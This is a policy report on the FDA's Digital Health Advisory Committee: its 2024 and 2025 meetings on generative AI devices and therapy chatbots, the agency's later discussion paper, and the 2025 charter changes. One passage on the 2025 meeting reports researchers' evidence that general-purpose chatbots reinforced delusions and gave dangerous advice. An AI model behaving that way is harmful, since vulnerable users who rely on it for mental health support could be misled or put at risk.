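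At the first meeting, FDA asked what it should require of medical devices that depend on generative AI, before and after they go on sale. FDA's *24 Hour Summary of the Digital Health Advisory Committee* (2024) gives two reasons why these devices are hard to evaluate. Their output varies and may have no clear limits, so a manufacturer cannot test every answer a chatbot might give. Many also rely on a foundation model, a large general-purpose AI model that often comes from another company. That company may change the model at any time, and the manufacturer may know little about the data used to train it.

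Members advised FDA to ask manufacturers how often a device makes things up, how much its answers vary when someone repeats a question, and how well it works for different groups of patients. They suggested a standard data sheet for this information. If the manufacturer could say little about the foundation model, members thought a plan for monitoring the device after sale was especially important, and they wanted FDA to see it before authorizing the device.

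Monitoring was the main subject of the second day, according to FDA's *Summary Minutes for Day 2* (2024). Members proposed comparing each hospital's data with the training data to detect when the two had diverged, and recording how often clinicians corrected the device. They also wanted registries or similar arrangements to send performance data back to community hospitals, which may not be able to produce it themselves.

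FDA asked the committee only discussion questions, and the agency's summary records no vote. The summary often reports that the committee "generally agreed", which makes it hard to tell how far members differed. Craven (2024), in *Generative AI*, reported that participants sometimes disagreed on the first day. The advice was also general. For example, members listed what manufacturers should measure, but the summary gives no maximum acceptable error rate. More exact answers were probably not possible because FDA had asked about every kind of generative AI device at once.

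### Generative AI for mental health, November 2025

FDA held the second meeting online and chose a narrower subject, generative AI for mental health. FDA's *Digital Health Advisory Committee; Notice of Meeting; Establishment of a Public Docket* (2025) cited growing demand for mental health care and a shortage of professionals to provide it. Michelle Tarver, the director of CDRH, told the committee that FDA had authorized more than 1,200 AI-enabled devices, but none that used generative AI for mental health.

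This time FDA described a hypothetical device. A doctor prescribes a therapy chatbot to an adult with major depression who has refused to see a therapist. FDA asked about the benefits and risks, the evidence it should demand, monitoring and labeling. It then changed the case in stages:

- The manufacturer sells the chatbot without a prescription to people who already have a diagnosis of depression.
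- The chatbot diagnoses and treats depression by itself.
- It diagnoses and treats several conditions related to sadness.
- The patients are 21 or younger.

The committee saw wider access to care as a benefit of the prescription version, according to FDA's *24 Hour Summary of the Digital Health Advisory Committee* (2025). Members wanted a clinician to examine the patient first and agree on a plan in case symptoms worsened. They also doubted that trials should compare the chatbot with a waiting list. People on a waiting list get no treatment, so such a trial cannot show whether the chatbot is better than other help.

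The committee considered all the versions sold without a prescription much riskier. FDA's *Digital Health Advisory Committee (DHAC) Meeting Brief Summary* (2025) reports that members would consider the first only for mild depression, and only with evidence as strong as they would require for supervised use. A device that made its own diagnoses would have to rule out other illnesses and detect suicide risk, and members thought AI systems of the time could not do either reliably. They rated the version for several conditions the riskiest of the three. For children and adolescents, they wanted large pediatric trials and continuous clinician oversight.

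The minutes record no vote at this meeting either, but the advice was more useful than in 2024 because FDA had asked about specific uses. A company planning to sell a therapy chatbot over the counter could tell from the minutes which features would worry the committee most.

Ami Bhatt, the chair, said at the start that the meeting would not focus on general-purpose AI tools. Many speakers wanted to discuss them anyway. Researchers from Carnegie Mellon and the University of Texas at Austin presented evidence that general-purpose chatbots could reinforce delusions and give dangerous advice. The head of Generation Patient, an advocacy group, asked FDA to regulate AI companions as medical devices. A psychologist from Slingshot AI, which makes a chatbot for stress and relationship problems, asked the committee to affirm that wellness products like this chatbot could remain low-risk under existing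 guidance.

In *Paranoid Android*, the law firm AGG wrote that the key question to emerge from the meeting was whether FDA should regulate mental health chatbots as devices at all. The committee agreed that FDA needed to distinguish wellness products from medical care, especially for children, but FDA had not asked the committee where to draw the line.

### What FDA did with the advice

It is hard to trace any FDA decision to the committee. On 7 January 2025, less than seven weeks after the first meeting, the agency announced draft guidance on managing AI-enabled devices throughout their life cycle. The committee probably had little influence on the draft, because FDA had been planning it since 2023. FDA (2025) listed a public workshop and its guiding principles for machine learning among its recent efforts in the announcement, but not the committee's meeting.

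The two meetings are most clearly linked to the discussion paper on generative AI devices that FDA issued on 18 August 2026. The law firm Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper* (2026) presents the discussion paper as a sequel to both meetings. In that paper, FDA used the same definition of a generative AI device as at the 2024 meeting.

The paper's approach to risk also closely resembles the committee's advice. In 2025, members agreed that an important early step would be a common way to classify devices by their impact and autonomy. They were responding to Andrew Trister of the health technology company Verily, who had described the six levels of autonomy that engineers use for self-driving cars. FDA's paper would assess risk by how independently a device acts and how serious the consequences of a wrong output would be, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's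 *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026). The resemblance is close enough that the meeting probably had some influence, although FDA already demanded more evidence for riskier devices and could have reached this approach without the committee.

The paper was issued solely for discussion, as Katten's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI* explains, and does not change any rules. Covington notes that many people had expected draft guidance. The paper drew more than 500 comments with competing advice, according to RAPS's *GenAI*. Taylor's (2026) *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* reports that FDA's top priorities for the fiscal year ending in September 2027 include drafting guidance on generative AI and finishing the life cycle guidance from January 2025. Those documents will be a better test of the committee's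 influence than the discussion paper.

### Subjects without a meeting

FDA has not convened the committee on most of the topics in its original remit, including virtual and augmented reality, wearables, remote patient monitoring, interoperability and decentralized clinical trials. Cybersecurity and real-world data came up only in the discussion of generative AI. The therapy chatbot was a digital therapeutic, so the committee has covered part of that field.

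Both meetings were about medical devices, although FDA created the committee to serve the whole agency. FDA has not devoted a meeting to the unintended consequences of its policies. At the 2025 meeting, most of the direct criticism came from outsiders. Diana Zuckerman of the National Center for Health Research argued that FDA's distinction between wellness tools and mental health devices was flawed because vulnerable users could move quickly from mild problems to a crisis. The head of a small software company complained that FDA review was costly and unpredictable. The committee could have examined either complaint under its original duties.

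FDA does not appear to have held or announced a DHAC meeting in 2026. At the end of June, the committee's page in the DHCoE section of FDA's site listed only the 2024 and 2025 meetings. The agency continued its digital health work without the committee. In July it named the glucose monitor maker Dexcom as the first participant in its digital health pilot, Reuter reported. CDRH also planned a public meeting for 25 September with a discussion group on AI and digital health, according to Newberger (2026) in *FDA Turns the Spotlight on Regulatory Science*.

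### Fewer meetings and a limit on industry members

FDA's advisory committees together held 38 meetings in 2024 but only 11 from January to 6 November 2025, with two more scheduled, according to *FDA Advisory Committees* (2025) in Worst Pills, Best Pills News, published by the consumer group Public Citizen. DHAC met once in each year, so it did not contribute to the decline.

Some of the decline reflected doubts about meetings on individual drugs. George Tidmarsh, then head of FDA's drug center, called them redundant and wanted to spend the time on "the big questions". He later appeared to soften those remarks, and he resigned in November 2025, according to BioSpace's *FDA Went Against Adcomm Votes More, Held Fewer Meetings in 2025*. His objection should not apply to DHAC, which FDA created to discuss broad questions.

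Other explanations could apply to any committee. BioSpace's *FDA’s end to 9-month adcomm drought a ‘narrow restart’* quotes Kristina Capiak, a consultant at Arthur D. Little, who pointed to leadership changes and a staff shortage. Meetings need planning, so they are among the first activities to be disrupted. Public Citizen also objected that Commissioner Martin Makary was instead convening "expert panels", whose members FDA's leaders chose and which lacked the safeguards of the advisory committee process.

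In April 2025, Makary restricted employees of FDA-regulated companies from serving as official members of advisory committees. He said their membership represented a "cozy relationship" that worried many Americans, according to the FDA. The policy allows exceptions when a statute requires an industry representative and, in rare cases, when only a company employee has the necessary expertise. Employees may still attend meetings and present their views.

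The limit could change who represents industry on DHAC, because employees of large manufacturers held all the primary places in the original pool. FDA never gave the industry representatives a vote, and the committee has not voted on anything, but a representative at the table can question other speakers and respond throughout the day. A speaker at the public hearing gets only a few minutes. Company executives had a chance to speak at the November 2025 hearing, as did Andy Molnar, an alternate in the original industry pool.

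Industry can also have influence through other members. *Patient and Consumer Reps on FDA Advisory Committees* (Millman, 2026) describes University of Southern California research showing that these representatives often have ties to groups that receive money from drug companies. FDA has paid less attention to these ties, even though Makary's policy promised patients and caregivers a larger role. The finding concerns drug industry money, so it may not apply to DHAC.

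### The charter filed on 24 October 2025

FDA filed the new charter two years after founding the committee, when the charter was due for renewal. The table compares the new charter with the terms FDA announced in 2023. The right-hand column comes from FDA's published charter.

| Subject | 2023 terms | October 2025 charter |
|---|---|---|
| Voting members | Core of nine, including the chair | At least two, including the chair |
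| Length of service | Up to four years | Up to four years or less, at the Commissioner's discretion |
| Meetings | No number in the notice | As needed, with no duty to meet each year |
| Main duties | Advise on new approaches, promote innovation, and identify risks, barriers or unintended consequences of FDA policy | Review data on safety, effectiveness and appropriate use |
| Consumer representative | Optional, with a vote | Optional, without a vote |
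| Industry representatives | Nonvoting, for particular meetings | Nonvoting; no current employees of regulated companies unless a statute requires an industry representative |
| Estimated yearly cost | Not in the notice | $85,578, plus $105,723 for half a staff post |

The lower minimum is the most striking change. Two people could not cover digital health, and it is hard to see how they could meet FACA's requirement for a fair balance of views. But FDA can add temporary voting members from its other committees or its consultants, so it could keep a very small core and choose the other experts for each subject. That would help with specialized topics such as cybersecurity, but it would also let FDA choose most of the voters after deciding what to ask them.

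The charter is less clear about removing members. They serve at the discretion of the Commissioner or a designee, but the charter also allows FDA to end a term early for "good cause", such as frequent absence or a bias that prevents objective advice. FDA would decide what counts as good cause, so the good-cause provision may offer members little protection.

The new duties are closer to those of a committee that reviews products. They no longer include the phrase about unintended consequences, although the committee may still consider "any related issues" and the quality of FDA's research program. FDA could therefore still ask the committee whether one of its policies was causing harm, but a member who raised the subject unasked could no longer cite an explicit duty to do so.

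The consumer representative can no longer vote. This has had no practical effect so far because the committee has not held a vote, but it would matter if FDA asked for one.

FDA's *Charter of the Vaccines and Related Biological Products Advisory Committee*, which the agency filed on 31 December 2025, has nearly the same provisions as DHAC's new charter on members' service, meetings, duties and industry employees. It also makes consumer representatives nonvoting. These changes therefore look like a policy for FDA's committees generally rather than a judgment about digital health.

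DHAC's minimum of two voting members is much lower than the minimums for FDA's vaccine and cancer drugs committees. The vaccine committee must have at least 15, and FDA (2026) set the minimum for the cancer drugs committee at 13 in an August 2026 notice. The phrase "at least" seems to be standard, but FDA has not explained why it chose such a low number for DHAC.

The cost estimate suggests that FDA planned for DHAC to have more than two members. DHAC's expected operating cost is $85,578, compared with $69,893 for the vaccine committee, which has a far larger minimum membership. Both figures include members' pay and travel but not staff support.

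### What had changed by late 2026

FDA had made little visible use of its new freedom by the middle of 2026. In April, the committee's main web page, *Digital Health Advisory Committee*, still listed the original duties, including the one about unintended consequences. At the end of June, the committee's page in DHCoE's section still described a core of nine voting members. FDA may not have updated these pages, and the charter takes precedence over them. The roster is better evidence, and in May 2026 it showed all nine original members and no vacancies.

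The committee could still shrink without FDA removing anyone. Two members' terms were due to end in July 2026, and three more end a year later. The five include the only psychologist and the only machine learning specialist. If FDA replaced none of them, the committee would have four of its original members by August 2027. Only three of them could vote, because the fourth is the consumer representative, but three voting members would still satisfy the charter.

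On 30 September 2026, FDA announced a nationwide recruitment drive for its advisory committees, with one call for scientific and technical voting members and another for consumer representatives (FDA, 2026). The first call covered all committees with current or expected vacancies. FDA gave oncology, cardiovascular medicine, neurology, genetics and medical devices as examples of the fields it needed, but did not include digital health among them.

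FDA's leadership has also changed. Makary resigned in May 2026, and Kyle Diamantas, the acting commissioner who announced the recruitment drive, submitted a resignation effective 4 December. Sara Brenner will be the next acting commissioner (Bascom and Cooper, 2026, *HHS names new acting FDA commissioner*). She signed DHAC's 2025 charter as principal deputy commissioner. That charter expires on 24 October 2027 unless FDA renews it.
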